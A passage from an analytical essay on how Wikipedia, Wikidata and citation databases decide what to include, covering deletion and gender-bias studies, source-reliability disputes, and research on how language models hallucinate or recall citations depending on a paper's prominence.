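American conservatives have attacked the list since at least 2019, when editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz made the case against it in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he argues that the list conflicts with Wikipedia's promise of neutrality. It rates CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable, but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. It gives the Southern Poverty Law Center its top rating, while the conservative Heritage Foundation is both deprecated and blacklisted. Cruz concludes that Wikipedia's slant will also shape future technology, because every major language model has learned from the site.

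Cruz also complains about notability. After a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska to death on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina, some editors tried to remove the article about the killing on the grounds that it was not notable. They had an argument, since under the guideline a brief burst of news may not demonstrate notability. But the guideline leaves so much to judgement that it's unclear from this case whether they were applying a rule or using it as a pretext.

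Other critics count the outlets that Wikipedia allows as sources. Hoft (2026), in *EXCLUSIVE REPORT*, found that it allowed 37 of 75 left-wing outlets and two of 75 right-wing ones. Hoft chose the outlets himself, and Wikipedia has deprecated his own site, The Gateway Pundit. Even in a fair sample, the gap could come from editors' politics or from a real difference in accuracy. To separate the two, someone would have to measure the outlets' accuracy without relying on Wikipedia's editors or their critics.

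In *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, Olohan (2025) calls Wikipedia's source list in effect a blacklist of right-leaning outlets and says that Wales admitted relying on legacy media. In *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, Wilmot (2026) recounts Wales's defense of ranking sources, which is that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight than a claim in a tabloid. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, told Brodkin (2025), in *Ted Cruz doesn't seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, that much of Cruz's letter rests on misunderstandings. The foundation has also said that it does not intervene when editors classify sources.

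Defenders can add that the list restricts left-wing outlets too. Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats on the same day in 2018 as Breitbart News. This disproves the claim that the list restricts only right-wing outlets, but it doesn't show that editors apply the same standard to both sides. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that Wikipedia took sides against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories by classifying sources, and that many people see the result as liberal in American terms. If he is right, the list changed Wikipedia's content, as critics say, but defenders may still be right about accuracy.

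The dispute has grown sharper in 2026. *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (News/Talk 1130 WISN, 2026) reports that lawmakers, including the House Oversight Committee, have opened investigations into alleged bias and manipulation, and that Wikipedia blocked Sanger after he campaigned for reform. An outlet's reliability rating can also change with its management. The Wikipedia Flood (2026), a blog that accuses Wikipedia of anti-Israel bias, reported in August that editors were debating whether CBS News was still reliable under Bari Weiss. One long-serving editor worried that the network would disregard experts, while the blog saw a double standard. The debate was unresolved at that point.

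### Inclusionists and deletionists

Editors also disagree about how strict the notability test itself should be. Inclusionists want Wikipedia to keep most of what people care to write. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An online encyclopedia has practically unlimited space, so an obscure article doesn't displace anything.
2. Readers who have no interest in the subject never need to see the article.
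3. Nobody can predict which knowledge will prove useful, and articles that start badly often improve.
4. Deleting an article wastes its writers' work and may drive them away.
5. Editors should therefore delete an article only if it does harm.

The investor Paul Graham argued similarly, asking what harm many articles on obscure subjects could do if readers can still find everything else. Andrew Lih had been a deletionist but changed sides after an administrator quickly deleted his article on the social network Pownce as advertising.

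Deletionists start from a different scarcity:

1. Every article needs people to watch it for errors, vandalism and advertising, and volunteers have limited time even if the servers have unlimited space.
2. When a subject has no independent coverage, most of the available information comes from the subject itself, its admirers or its enemies.
3. Editors can't properly check such information, so hoaxes, advertisements and malicious rumours can survive.
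4. Readers trust the encyclopedia as a whole, so bad articles on trivial subjects damage the good ones.
5. Editors should therefore insist on independent coverage before they accept an article.

Inclusionists can argue that notability seems unnecessary because verifiability already forbids unsupported claims. But verifiability works only when somebody checks, and it is better at keeping out hoaxes than advertising. A company's website can verify its founding date, products and prizes, and an article containing only such facts would be accurate but promotional. Wikipedia's page on the two prongs of notability also gives a practical reason for the rule. Without substantial independent sources, editors may have only half a paragraph to write.

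The case for strict rules is strongest for living people. An article about a private person who was once in the news might consist almost entirely of one accusation, and few editors would be watching it. The guideline therefore advises against biographies of low-profile people whom reliable sources cover only in connection with a single event. It also makes sense that the rules are stricter for companies, which have products to sell, than for villages. An article about a village or a nineteenth-century lighthouse is unlikely to libel anyone or serve as advertising.

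Language models weaken the inclusionists' second premise, because a model can learn from an article that no human opens. An unnoticed hoax or an unnecessary deletion could therefore do more damage than it once did. Some editors have promoted merging as a compromise since 2004. It keeps the checked facts without requiring a separate page for each subject.

### Other languages and spoken knowledge

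Each language edition sets its own standards, so a topic can qualify for an article in one and not in another. The journalist Kai Biermann described the German edition as dominated by "exclusionists" and the English one as inclusionist. His colleague Torsten Kleinz noted that the English edition was stricter about who could create an article, since it required people to register first and the German edition did not.

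Wikipedia's language editions also differ in which sources they accept. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, an EU unit that tracks disinformation, reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted. A model trained on several editions may therefore learn claims that English editors have excluded.

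Wikipedia's rules exclude almost all knowledge that people hold only in memory and speech. If forty elders in a village agree on who founded it, their agreement isn't a published source, so it fails verifiability before notability is considered. If an anthropologist publishes interviews with the elders, editors can cite them, but interviews are primary sources and don't count towards notability. For the founder to get an article, someone else, and preferably more than one person, would normally need to write about the interviews in detail. Each step takes money and access to a publisher, which the village may not have.

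Relaxing the rule would also make false claims harder to catch, because a reader in another country can't check what an elder said, and anyone inventing a founder could claim to have heard the story from an elder. One of the Wikimedia Foundation's two main strategic goals is "knowledge equity", which means focusing on communities left out by power and privilege. Cruz's letter cites this goal as evidence of left-wing bias.

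Spoken knowledge is an unusual case in terms of the effect on language models. If nobody has written down the founder's story, a model trained on text could not learn it even if Wikipedia had no citation rule.

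## Which articles are deleted, and whether the rules are applied evenly

English Wikipedia has three processes for deleting articles, and editors debate the deletion in only one of them. Any editor can nominate an article for deletion, but only administrators, who are editors with extra technical powers, can delete it.

- Speedy deletion is for pages that plainly don't belong, such as vandalism, advertising, copyright violations and articles that make no claim that their subject is important. An administrator can delete these on sight. In August 2025 editors extended the criteria to articles consisting mainly of poor AI-generated text.
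- Proposed deletion is for cases where the nominator expects no opposition. An administrator deletes the article unless somebody objects within seven days.
- A deletion discussion is for everything else. Editors argue on a public page for about a week, and then an administrator usually decides what they have agreed.

A discussion has four main outcomes, which leave different amounts of text for anyone who copies the encyclopedia afterwards.

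| Outcome | What happens | What a later copy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The article stays, which is also the result if editors can't agree | The whole article |
| Delete | An administrator removes the page from public view | No article |
| Merge | Editors move material into another article | Some of the text, under another title |
| Redirect | The old title now leads to another article | The title and a pointer, but usually none of the text |

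Copies of Wikipedia made before the deletion still contain the article. The deletion discussion also stays public, so the subject's name still appears there. After a speedy deletion, the only public trace on Wikipedia is a log entry giving the reason. Other websites have sometimes saved deleted articles. One of them, Deletionpedia, collected about 63,000 between February and September 2008 but seems to have stopped working in 2023.

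### Donna Strickland and Clarice Phelps

When Donna Strickland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018, Wikipedia had no article about her, although her two co-winners had been in it since 2005. An editor had created an article about her on 7 March 2014, but somebody flagged it for speedy deletion within six minutes, and an administrator deleted it shortly afterwards (Tripodi, 2021, *Ms. Categorized*). Other editors later wrote a draft, but it never became an article because reviewers didn't consider her notable enough (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024, *Survival of the Notable*).

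The declined draft is the clearer example of a misjudgement about notability, because Tripodi doesn't give the recorded reason for the 2014 deletion, and speedy deletion can happen for many reasons besides notability. Neither attempt failed in a deletion discussion, so a researcher who collected only those discussions would miss the best-known case.

Clarice Phelps's article did go through a deletion discussion. The physicist Jessica Wade created it in September 2018. According to some accounts, editors deleted it three times in one week, but XOR'easter and Bayer checked the log for *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions* (2023) and found one deletion in February 2019 and two in April. Editors then worked on it as a draft and restored it for good in February 2020.

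The editors who wanted to delete the article on Phelps had a reasonable case under the rules. Her name was missing from the articles announcing the element's discovery, and most descriptions of her work were on her employer's website, which isn't an independent source. By early 2020 several publications had written about the dispute, so the deletions had produced some of the coverage she had lacked.

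### Deletions within minutes

Deleted articles are hard to study because the public can't read them. In *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia*, Gelley (2013) checked the list of speedy deletion candidates about every 12 minutes from October to December 2011 and saved each page before an administrator could remove it. Gelley collected 2,495 deleted articles this way, most of them deleted for lack of notability, and compared them with 1,386 similar articles that survived.

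Many of the deletions looked justified. Of the deleted articles, 77% had no references, compared with 44% of those kept, and about 15% were probably autobiographies. But editors nominated 47% of the deleted articles for deletion less than ten minutes after their creation, which hardly gives a writer time to add a second source. New contributors were affected most, since 76% of the deleted articles came from people who had joined Wikipedia that day.

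Editors had once nominated 7% of the surviving articles for speedy deletion on notability grounds, and all of these later became ordinary articles. This figure covers only the mistakes that somebody corrected, so it isn't an error rate. Nobody knows how many of the 2,495 deleted articles would have developed in the same way.

### Two million biographies

Huq and Ciampaglia assembled what was then the largest collection of biographies nominated for deletion and published the study in a journal in November 2025. The 2024 version of the study covers 1,975,779 biographies and the period from January 2001 to November 2023. Women are the subjects of 19.8% of the biographies but 25.5% of the 84,366 that editors nominated for deletion. Editors nominated about 5.5% of the women's biographies and 4.0% of the men's.

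These raw rates could mislead, because a biography from 2003 has had twenty years in which somebody might nominate it and one from last month has had almost none. Women's biographies are also more often about living people, whom editors nominate more readily. Huq and Ciampaglia therefore used survival analysis, a method for studying how long something lasts before a particular event, such as a machine before it fails. Here the event is nomination. The share of biographies that reach age *t* without it is

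S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …, up to age *t*,

where *n* is the number of biographies still under observation at each age and *d* is the number that editors nominate at that age.

Suppose there are 1,000 new biographies and editors nominate 20 on the first day. Another 180 are so new that the data end before their second day. Editors nominate 8 of the remaining 800 on the second day. The estimated share not nominated on either day is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%. The 180 newest biographies count only for the first day, so the calculation doesn't assume that they are never nominated.

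A second formula compares different kinds of biography at the same age:

nomination rate at age *t* = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

λ₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, each *x* is a characteristic (1 for a woman and 0 for a man, say), and each β measures how much that characteristic matters. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the number by which the characteristic multiplies the rate.

| Characteristic | β | Hazard ratio |
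|---|---|---|
| Subject is a woman | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| Subject was born before 1907, compared with a living subject | −1.59 | 0.20 |
| Each year of Wikipedia's age when the article began | −0.02 | 0.98 |

Among biographies of the same age that haven't yet been nominated for deletion, a woman's is 26% more likely to be nominated than a comparable man's. Huq and Ciampaglia describe this as 26% faster nomination, but it doesn't mean that the wait is 26% shorter. Most biographies of either sex are never nominated.

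Biographies of people born before 1907 are nominated for deletion much less often, but the gap between women and men is about 1.5 times as wide among them. Huq and Ciampaglia call this a double penalty for historical women. The phrase is a little misleading, since editors nominate historical women's biographies less often than those of living women. In Wikipedia's first years, editors nominated women's biographies more slowly than men's, but since about 2006 they have nominated women's faster.

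### After the nomination

Once a discussion begins, women's biographies do better. Editors deleted 45.9% of those they discussed and 52.4% of the men's. Whether women lose overall depends on both stages together:

P(deleted) = P(nominated) × P(deleted | nominated).

Editors nominated 5.5% of women's biographies for deletion and deleted 45.9% of those, or about 2.5% of all women's biographies. For men, they nominated 4.0% and deleted 52.4% of those, or about 2.1% overall. Women's biographies were therefore deleted at a higher rate, even though each nomination was less likely to end in deletion. If the women's overall rate had matched the men's, editors would have deleted roughly 1,700 fewer women's biographies over 22 years. This rough estimate doesn't adjust for age or living status.

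Decisions to delete women's biographies also took longer, even after Huq and Ciampaglia controlled for the number of participants and the number and length of their messages. They suggest that editors found these cases harder to agree on. That is plausible, but women's biographies also had fewer deletions, and in a model with several competing outcomes, fewer deletions can lower the rate of reaching "delete" even if the decisions are no slower.

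The most striking asymmetry is in merges and redirects. When editors merged or redirected a woman's biography into another article, that article was a man's biography about 20% of the time. Fewer than 2% of the men's biographies that were merged or redirected went into a woman's. Huq and Ciampaglia shuffled the destinations at random 1,000 times and never got a similar pattern, so the larger supply of men's biographies doesn't explain it. The group is small, at around 270 women, but each now appears in the encyclopedia mainly as part of a man's life, and anyone who looks up her name is sent to his article.

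Huq and Ciampaglia identified deleted biographies by matching their titles to people in Wikidata, so they missed anyone who had no item there. The most obscure people whose biographies were deleted are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. Deletion is also often temporary. The researchers found 28,244 biographies that editors had recreated after deletion.

### How the studies fit together

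Tripodi reached a similar result from a narrower dataset, 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women's share of Wikipedia's biographies rose from about 17% to 18% in that time, but their share of nominations was usually above 25%, and was 41% in April 2017. Editors kept about 25% of the nominated biographies of women and 17% of those of men. Tripodi calls a kept article a miscategorisation, because somebody had treated a notable person as non-notable.

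These keep rates are far below those in Huq and Ciampaglia's data, where editors kept 48% of the articles about women and 42% of those about men. The gap is probably due in part to the obscure people missing from their data. Huq and Ciampaglia also count discussions that ended without agreement as keeps.

The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's community newspaper, objected that Tripodi hadn't controlled for other differences between the two groups. For example, new articles are nominated for deletion most often, and campaigns to write about women had increased women's share of new articles. Women could therefore be overrepresented among nominations even if editors paid no attention to gender. Huq and Ciampaglia largely avoid this problem by comparing articles of the same age. They don't control for the number of references, the subject's profession or the writer's experience, and Gelley's results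 suggest that experience matters a lot. If beginners write more of the women's biographies, some of the remaining 26% may be due to the writers' inexperience.

Separating nomination from the verdict resolves an apparent contradiction with Adams, Brückner and Naslund's *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?* The paper found that editors were no more likely to delete women's pages than men's, and tentatively concluded that the main problem is that women are less likely to have a page at all. One editor can nominate an article quickly, but a group usually decides whether to delete it. Nominators can be hasty about women's articles and the group can correct many of their mistakes, leaving little difference in how often women's and men's articles are deleted.

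Women are only 19.8% of the biographies in Huq and Ciampaglia's data, even counting those that editors deleted after discussion. Deletion discussions therefore can't be the main reason that Wikipedia has four times as many biographies of men as of women, which supports the point about missing pages.

*Exploring Systematic Bias through Article Deletions on Wikipedia from a Behavioral Perspective* (Worku, Bipat and colleagues, 2020) found no systematic bias in either nominations or deletions, so the difference between those stages doesn't reconcile its results with Tripodi's. Worku, Bipat and colleagues took subject keywords from magazines with mainly male or mainly female readers, matched them to Wikipedia articles, and searched the deletion records for each one. They weren't studying biographies, and editors could treat an article on mug cakes fairly and still be quick to doubt a female chemist's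 notability.

Results from other languages are mixed. Franziska Martini found that when articles on German Wikipedia were nominated for deletion, editors questioned the notability of women more often than that of men and argued about women at greater length. A 2026 study of Chinese Wikipedia compared editors who write in traditional characters with those who write in simplified ones. Traditional-script editors are the larger group, even though simplified-script readers outnumber traditional-script readers by roughly 45 to 1 worldwide, but deletions didn't consistently favour either group. Notability was the most common reason for deletion, and more than a quarter of deletions had no stated reason.

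### Women in Red

Some Wikipedia editors have organised to write missing biographies of women. The largest effort, Women in Red, began in 2015 and is named after the red links that mark pages Wikipedia doesn't have. Since then, women's share of biographies has risen from about 15% to 19%.

Members also have to defend their articles against deletion. Tripodi attended 15 events at which volunteers wrote about women, and interviewed 33 participants. Some saw editors nominate an article for deletion during the event. Women in Red now runs a bot that warns members when one of their articles faces deletion. This makes Tripodi's keep rates harder to interpret. Editors may keep more of the nominated articles about women because the nominations were weaker, or because an organised group improves the articles once they are nominated.

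One of Tripodi's figures looks doubtful. She reports that women's share of biographies fell from 17.90% to 17.53% within a week in February 2018, and attributes the fall to deletions. With about 1.5 million biographies on the site, that would require deleting more than 6,000 biographies of women in a week. Huq and Ciampaglia count only 9,432 biographies of women deleted after discussion in 22 years, so a change in the counting method seems more likely.

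The threat of deletion also affects what people write. A leading member told Tripodi that she avoids rising scientists such as Phelps and instead writes about dead women, whom other editors are less likely to notice. Huq and Ciampaglia's hazard ratios suggest this is a sensible strategy. But deletion statistics don't include the articles she decides not to write.

### Can anyone measure notability?

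To show that editors apply a rule unevenly, a researcher has to compare people who satisfy it equally well. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, tried to do this for 843 academics whose articles editors had nominated for deletion. They measured each person's online presence, mainly through mentions in the news. White men with more presence were more likely to keep their articles, but they found no statistically significant relation among white women or among people of colour. They also examined cases in which editors called an article "too soon", meaning that the person might attract enough coverage later, and concluded that editors used the label inconsistently.

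XOR'easter and Bayer reject almost all of this. Wikipedia tells editors not to judge notability by counting search results, and academics can qualify through citations that neither news stories nor a web search would capture. For example, the economist Sudha Shenoy had a very high score for online presence but few citations. "Too soon" comes from an essay with no official force, and editors normally add it to a judgement they have already made on other grounds. The computer scientist David Eppstein, one of the editors whom Lemieux and colleagues quote, says he uses it to encourage editors to look again in later years.

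Another problem is that the sample had only 69 women of colour, compared with 419 white men, and a large difference in a group that small can fail to reach statistical significance. The gap in median scores between kept and deleted articles was in fact larger for women of colour than for white men. These objections are valid even though the critics, who were writing in Wikipedia's own newspaper, are not neutral.

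Every study of this kind may lack an independent quantity to measure, because notability on Wikipedia is a judgement editors make about sources. Search results, news mentions and the number of languages in which a person has an article are rough substitutes. They may also carry the bias researchers are looking for, if newspapers write less about women than about men who have done the same work.

Tripodi's approach offers a partial reply, because it uses the editors' own verdicts as the standard. If editors as a group keep a larger share of the women nominated for deletion than of the men, then by Wikipedia's own judgement the nominations of women were more often mistaken. This works only if the verdicts are fair, and it can still fail if the women and men nominated include different mixtures of hopeless and borderline cases. Researchers could instead check academics against Wikipedia's written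 criteria for them. Better still, they could show editors identical sets of sources with only the subject's gender changed, which none of these studies did.

Deletion decisions may depend partly on who takes part. Elijah Mayfield and Alan Black found that fewer than 1% of participants cast half the votes in discussions from 2005 to 2018, and that when the first vote was to delete, the article was deleted 84.5% of the time. Early voters may simply be good judges of which articles should be deleted. But if some close decisions depend on chance, researchers could use them to measure how an article affects a language model.

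Applying the rules consistently would not remove the whole imbalance. An editor who applied the coverage test to Phelps in 2019 exactly as written, without considering her race or gender, could still have voted to delete her article, because the people who announced the element's discovery had not named her.

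## Inclusion rules in knowledge graphs and citation databases

Clarice Phelps could probably have kept an entry in Wikidata all through the dispute over her Wikipedia article, because Wikidata's test is much easier to pass. Wikidata's entries are called items. According to Wikidata's *Help:Items*, in a version from March 2022, an item has to meet only one of three criteria:

- A Wikimedia site, such as any language edition of Wikipedia, has a page about the same thing.
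- The item stands for a clearly identifiable thing or idea that people can describe using "serious and publicly available references".
- It fills a structural need, for example because other items have to link to it.

Wikipedia and Wikidata differ most in their rules about references. Wikipedia's notability guideline requires independent sources that cover the subject in depth, but Wikidata's criterion includes neither condition, so a staff page or a museum catalogue might be enough.

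Wikidata's inclusion test is much easier to meet than Wikipedia's. In 1957 the botanist Alicia Lourteig examined a plant that Charles Darwin had collected on a Brazilian island, and recorded on a slip of paper which species she thought it was. *Wikidata for botanists* (von Mering, Leachman and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of the slip's own Wikidata item. The slip is identifiable and can be cited, but it would almost certainly fail Wikipedia's test, which would require independent writers to have covered the slip itself in detail.

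Wikidata has items for more than 12 million people, while Huq and Ciampaglia's data on English Wikipedia cover about 2 million biographies. Some of the other people have Wikipedia articles in other languages. But a loose inclusion rule doesn't ensure that everything eligible gets an item. Of the world's roughly 3,400 herbaria (collections of preserved plants), only 106 had Wikidata items with coordinates in December 2024, with an obvious gap in the Global South. No rule excludes the others, and von Mering and colleagues urge botanists to add them. Step 1 of the argument therefore mostly fails for herbaria, since the omissions depend on what volunteers have had time to add.

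An item can also help its subject get a Wikipedia article. Von Mering and colleagues suggest building up items for neglected botanists as a first step towards collecting the independent sources that an article needs.

Once an item is admitted to Wikidata, its contents have to fit the site's system of properties, such as "occupation" and "employer". Baker and Mahal (2024), in *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, compare that system with Beyond Notability, a knowledge base about women's work in archaeology, history and heritage between 1870 and 1950. They describe a tension between the details of historical lives and the logic of classification. For instance, a woman who spent years on excavations without pay or a title might easily qualify for a Wikidata item but still be hard to describe using the available properties.

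Wikidata may soon change its rule, which editors first drafted in 2013, when the graph was far smaller. In January 2026, a Wikidata newsletter announced a discussion about reforming the rule (Wikidata, 2026). By early March, the discussion was in its second round, and Wikidata was inviting comments on whether to turn an essay about self-promotion into policy (Wikidata, 2026).

Another change affects research papers, the most common kind of item. Von Mering and colleagues count nearly 45 million of them, or about 40% of all items, while The Signpost puts the share at about a third. The Signpost reported in February 2026 that the papers are now separate from the main graph. They still have items, but a program that queries only the main graph will miss them.

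### What a knowledge graph does for models

Researchers use knowledge graphs to write test questions for language models. A statement in Wikidata has three parts, such as *Alicia Lourteig, occupation, botanist*, which a program can turn into a question and its answer. Ferrando and colleagues drew their test entities from Wikidata. A test built this way leaves out any entity without a Wikidata item, so it can't measure how accurately models answer questions about that entity.

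Suppose that a share *s* of the entities people ask about are in the graph. Then

accuracy for users = *s* × accuracy on included entities + (1 − *s*) × accuracy on excluded ones.

A test drawn from a knowledge graph measures accuracy only on the entities the graph includes. If a hypothetical model answers 70% of questions about included entities correctly and 20% of questions about excluded ones, and 60% of users' questions are about included entities, the test shows 70% accuracy while users get 50%. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues largely avoided this problem in WildHallucinations by taking their entities from real conversations.

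Knowledge graphs and encyclopedias also help programs decide which entity a name refers to. This task, entity linking, usually has two stages. The program first looks up the name *m* in an inventory and retrieves a set of candidates *C*(*m*). It then scores each candidate *e* against the surrounding text and picks the best:

chosen entity = the *e* in *C*(*m*) with the highest score(*e*, surrounding text).

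A program that links names to entities can't choose an entity missing from its inventory. Some programs can answer "none of these". Without that option, a program whose inventory held only the basketball player Michael Jordan would attribute the computer scientist's papers to him. *Word Sense Disambiguation with Wikipedia Entities* surveys linking methods that use Wikipedia or something derived from it as the inventory. Decisions about notability therefore limit which entities these methods can link a name to.

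Search engines use knowledge graphs to fill the fact panels beside their results, so an entity missing from the graph is less likely to get a panel.

Measures of fame may themselves come from reference works. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* ranks people by how many Wikipedia editions cover them, how long their biographies are, how often people read them, how complete their basic data are, and how many external links Wikidata lists. Someone with a Wikidata item but no Wikipedia biography scores zero for both length and readership. The ranking therefore partly measures inclusion, which is a problem for a researcher who uses it to separate the effect of fame from the effect of inclusion.

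### How citation databases choose what to index

Citation databases record papers and the references between them. Two of the best known, Web of Science and Scopus, select whole journals, so whether a paper gets in usually depends on where it appeared.

| Database | Who decides | What gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Editors employed by its owner, Clarivate | Journals that pass 24 tests of quality, plus four tests of impact for its most selective indexes |
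| Scopus | Its owner, Elsevier, with a board of outside academics | Peer-reviewed journals with a record of regular publication and English titles and abstracts, among other conditions |
| OpenAlex | Nobody selects journal by journal | Works that its software finds in open sources, such as the publication registry Crossref and university repositories |

Journals in Portuguese or Korean can meet the requirement for English titles and abstracts, but it gives their editors extra work. In 2016 Philippe Mongeon and Adèle Paul-Hus compared Web of Science and Scopus with a large directory of journals. Both databases over-represented English-language journals and covered natural science, engineering and medicine more fully than the social sciences and humanities. According to Wikipedia's guideline for academics, both are also incomplete for less developed countries.

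A non-profit organisation launched OpenAlex in 2022. It has broader and more even language coverage, but it can still miss journals that don't register their articles or publish machine-readable records. This is more likely for small journals with no technical staff. Lucía Céspedes and colleagues also found that OpenAlex mislabels some works in other languages as English.

It's less clear how these rules would influence a model than how Wikipedia's would. Web of Science and Scopus sell access to their records, so they probably add little text to training data directly. A paper they exclude may still be free to read on the journal's website. Any effect would have to be mostly indirect, for example if researchers find indexed papers more easily, cite them more often and so repeat their titles in other texts.

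### Citation counts and what models remember

Language models cite much-cited papers more accurately than less-cited ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Nineteen of the papers didn't exist. For the other 81, Niimi measured how closely the generated reference resembled the real one, and found that this similarity correlated with the logarithm of the citation count at 0.75. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the generated and real references were almost identical.

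Niimi also reports that the more cited half of the references scored better for accuracy. This is weaker evidence because the comparison includes all 100 references, 19 of which were invented. Papers that don't exist have no citations, so the invented ones presumably fell in the less cited half and automatically lowered its score.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, ran a much larger test that starts from real papers. They collected 1.92 million and drew a sample of 9,108, spread across eight fields and 13 levels of citation. They gave three models each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it. Their main error rate is

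(*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*),

where *M* is the number of correct names, *H* the number of wrong names and *U* the number of real authors the model left out. If Li, Rossi and Khan wrote a paper and the model answers "Li, Rossi and Brown", the error rate is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

| Model | Error rate, 0 to 2 citations | Error rate, most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | above 98% | 36.4% |
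| DeepSeek-R1 | above 98% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 98% | 16.9% |

The odds of an error fell by about a third each time the citation count doubled, with field, year, title length and number of authors held constant. This pattern held in all eight fields but was weakest in materials science.

The prompt didn't allow the models to decline to answer, so the error rates would differ for an assistant that can. The format also encouraged extra names. When a paper had one author, GPT-4o listed 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. All three models are also more than a year old.

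A second experiment suggests that the models have learned more than they can produce. Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o the correct author list beside three lists of other researchers in the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it picked the right list 79% of the time after a correction for guessing. It may sometimes have matched names to a topic without recalling the paper. When Zhong and colleagues made this harder by swapping a real collaborator of the first author into the wrong lists, accuracy fell but stayed far above chance.

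They also looked inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. From a model's internal state just before it answered, they could predict about 60% of the variation in log citation counts, compared with 13% from the title alone. When they suppressed the direction corresponding to citation counts, the model made more mistakes on papers it had got right. This direction resembles the known-entity direction that Ferrando and colleagues found, except that it comes in degrees.

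Citation count most plausibly measures how often a paper's title and authors recur in training text. Neither study shows that getting into a citation database makes a model treat a paper as real. Niimi assumes the link between citation count and recurrence, while Zhong and colleagues checked it by searching two open training collections, one of 6.1 trillion tokens and one of 1.4 trillion, for 6,048 titles with their first authors. Papers with up to four citations hardly ever appeared, and papers with more than 128 appeared much more often on average.

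Database membership can't explain the pattern, because every paper in the test was in at least one index. Zhong and colleagues kept only English-language papers that they could match in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. Yet the models hardly knew the least cited papers' authors, and 37% of the 1.92 million papers had at most two citations. Membership might still help a little. Testing that would require comparing indexed and unindexed papers that occur equally often in the training text.

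The inclusion rules do affect the citation count itself. Every count comes from some database *D*, and

recorded citations of a paper = number of works in *D* that cite it.

Suppose 200 articles cite a Brazilian soil study, but only five of them are in journals that a citation database covers. The database would record five citations, even though the study's title may occur hundreds of times in a model's training text. A researcher who relied on that count would wrongly classify the study as obscure.

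### When a real paper counts as fake

Checking references by hand is slow, so larger studies use the databases as the standard of what exists. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models and compared each with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A program gave every match a score:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement).

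A citation counted as real if it scored at least 80 in any of the three databases. By that standard, 41.7% of the citations were hallucinated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, at 11.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 56.8%. Newer models weren't always better, as the previous Haiku had a rate of 48.8%. All ten models were small or mid-range and worked without web search.

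The overall hallucination rate depends heavily on the score a citation needs to count as real. More than half of the citations counted as hallucinations scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations in that range, it found 71 of them. If every citation scoring 65 or higher counts as real, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to about 17%, and Haiku 4.5's falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. Many of the citations that the stricter threshold rejects are therefore real papers with an error in the title, authors or year, which is a much smaller failure than inventing a paper.

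Some real papers had no adequate match at all. In a sample of 75 citations that the program had classed as hallucinated, the web search found 8. The size of this error can differ between groups of papers. If *f* is the share of citations that are truly fabricated and *u* is the share of real ones that the checker misses, then

measured rate = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

Suppose models fabricate 10% of citations in each of two fields. If a checker fails to find 5% of the real papers cited in one field and 30% in the other, and counts them as fabricated, the measured fabrication rates are 14.5% and 37%. The models look far worse in the second field, although they fabricate citations at the same rate in both.

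This matters for the gaps that Naser found between fields. The rate was 26.6% for language technology and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this to training data containing less structural engineering, whose journals mostly charge for access. That may well be right, but poorer matching in that field would produce the same order. The problem is more serious in a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues, which Naser cites. They checked 3,451 citations against Crossref alone and found hallucination rates above 80% for prompts that mentioned lower-income countries. Models probably do invent more about these countries, but this method would also count a correct citation as a hallucination if, for example, it was to a Malawian journal that had never registered with Crossref.

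Familiarity had a clearer effect within a single field. When Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on mental health, 6% of those on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Differences in indexing are unlikely to explain such a large gap within one medical specialty. In Naser's audit, all ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, with overall fabrication rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both rates are above the 41.7% average, probably because the average includes prompts that let the models choose from a list of real papers.

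The experiment doesn't support Naser's conclusion that asking models for references causes them to fabricate some. Naser bases this on 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for references, none of which contained any. But the instructions for those questions prohibited citing papers or authors, so the result shows only that the models followed the instructions.

The citations that Naser confirmed tend to be to papers that are easy to find. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% were free to read, compared with around 50% to 55% of the literature. The typical confirmed paper had several hundred citations or more, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Free papers are more likely to be in the training data, so a publisher's paywall may keep a paper from a model more effectively than any index does. The difference in free access may be exaggerated, though, because a citation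 had to be in a database to count as confirmed, and OpenAlex covers free papers particularly well.

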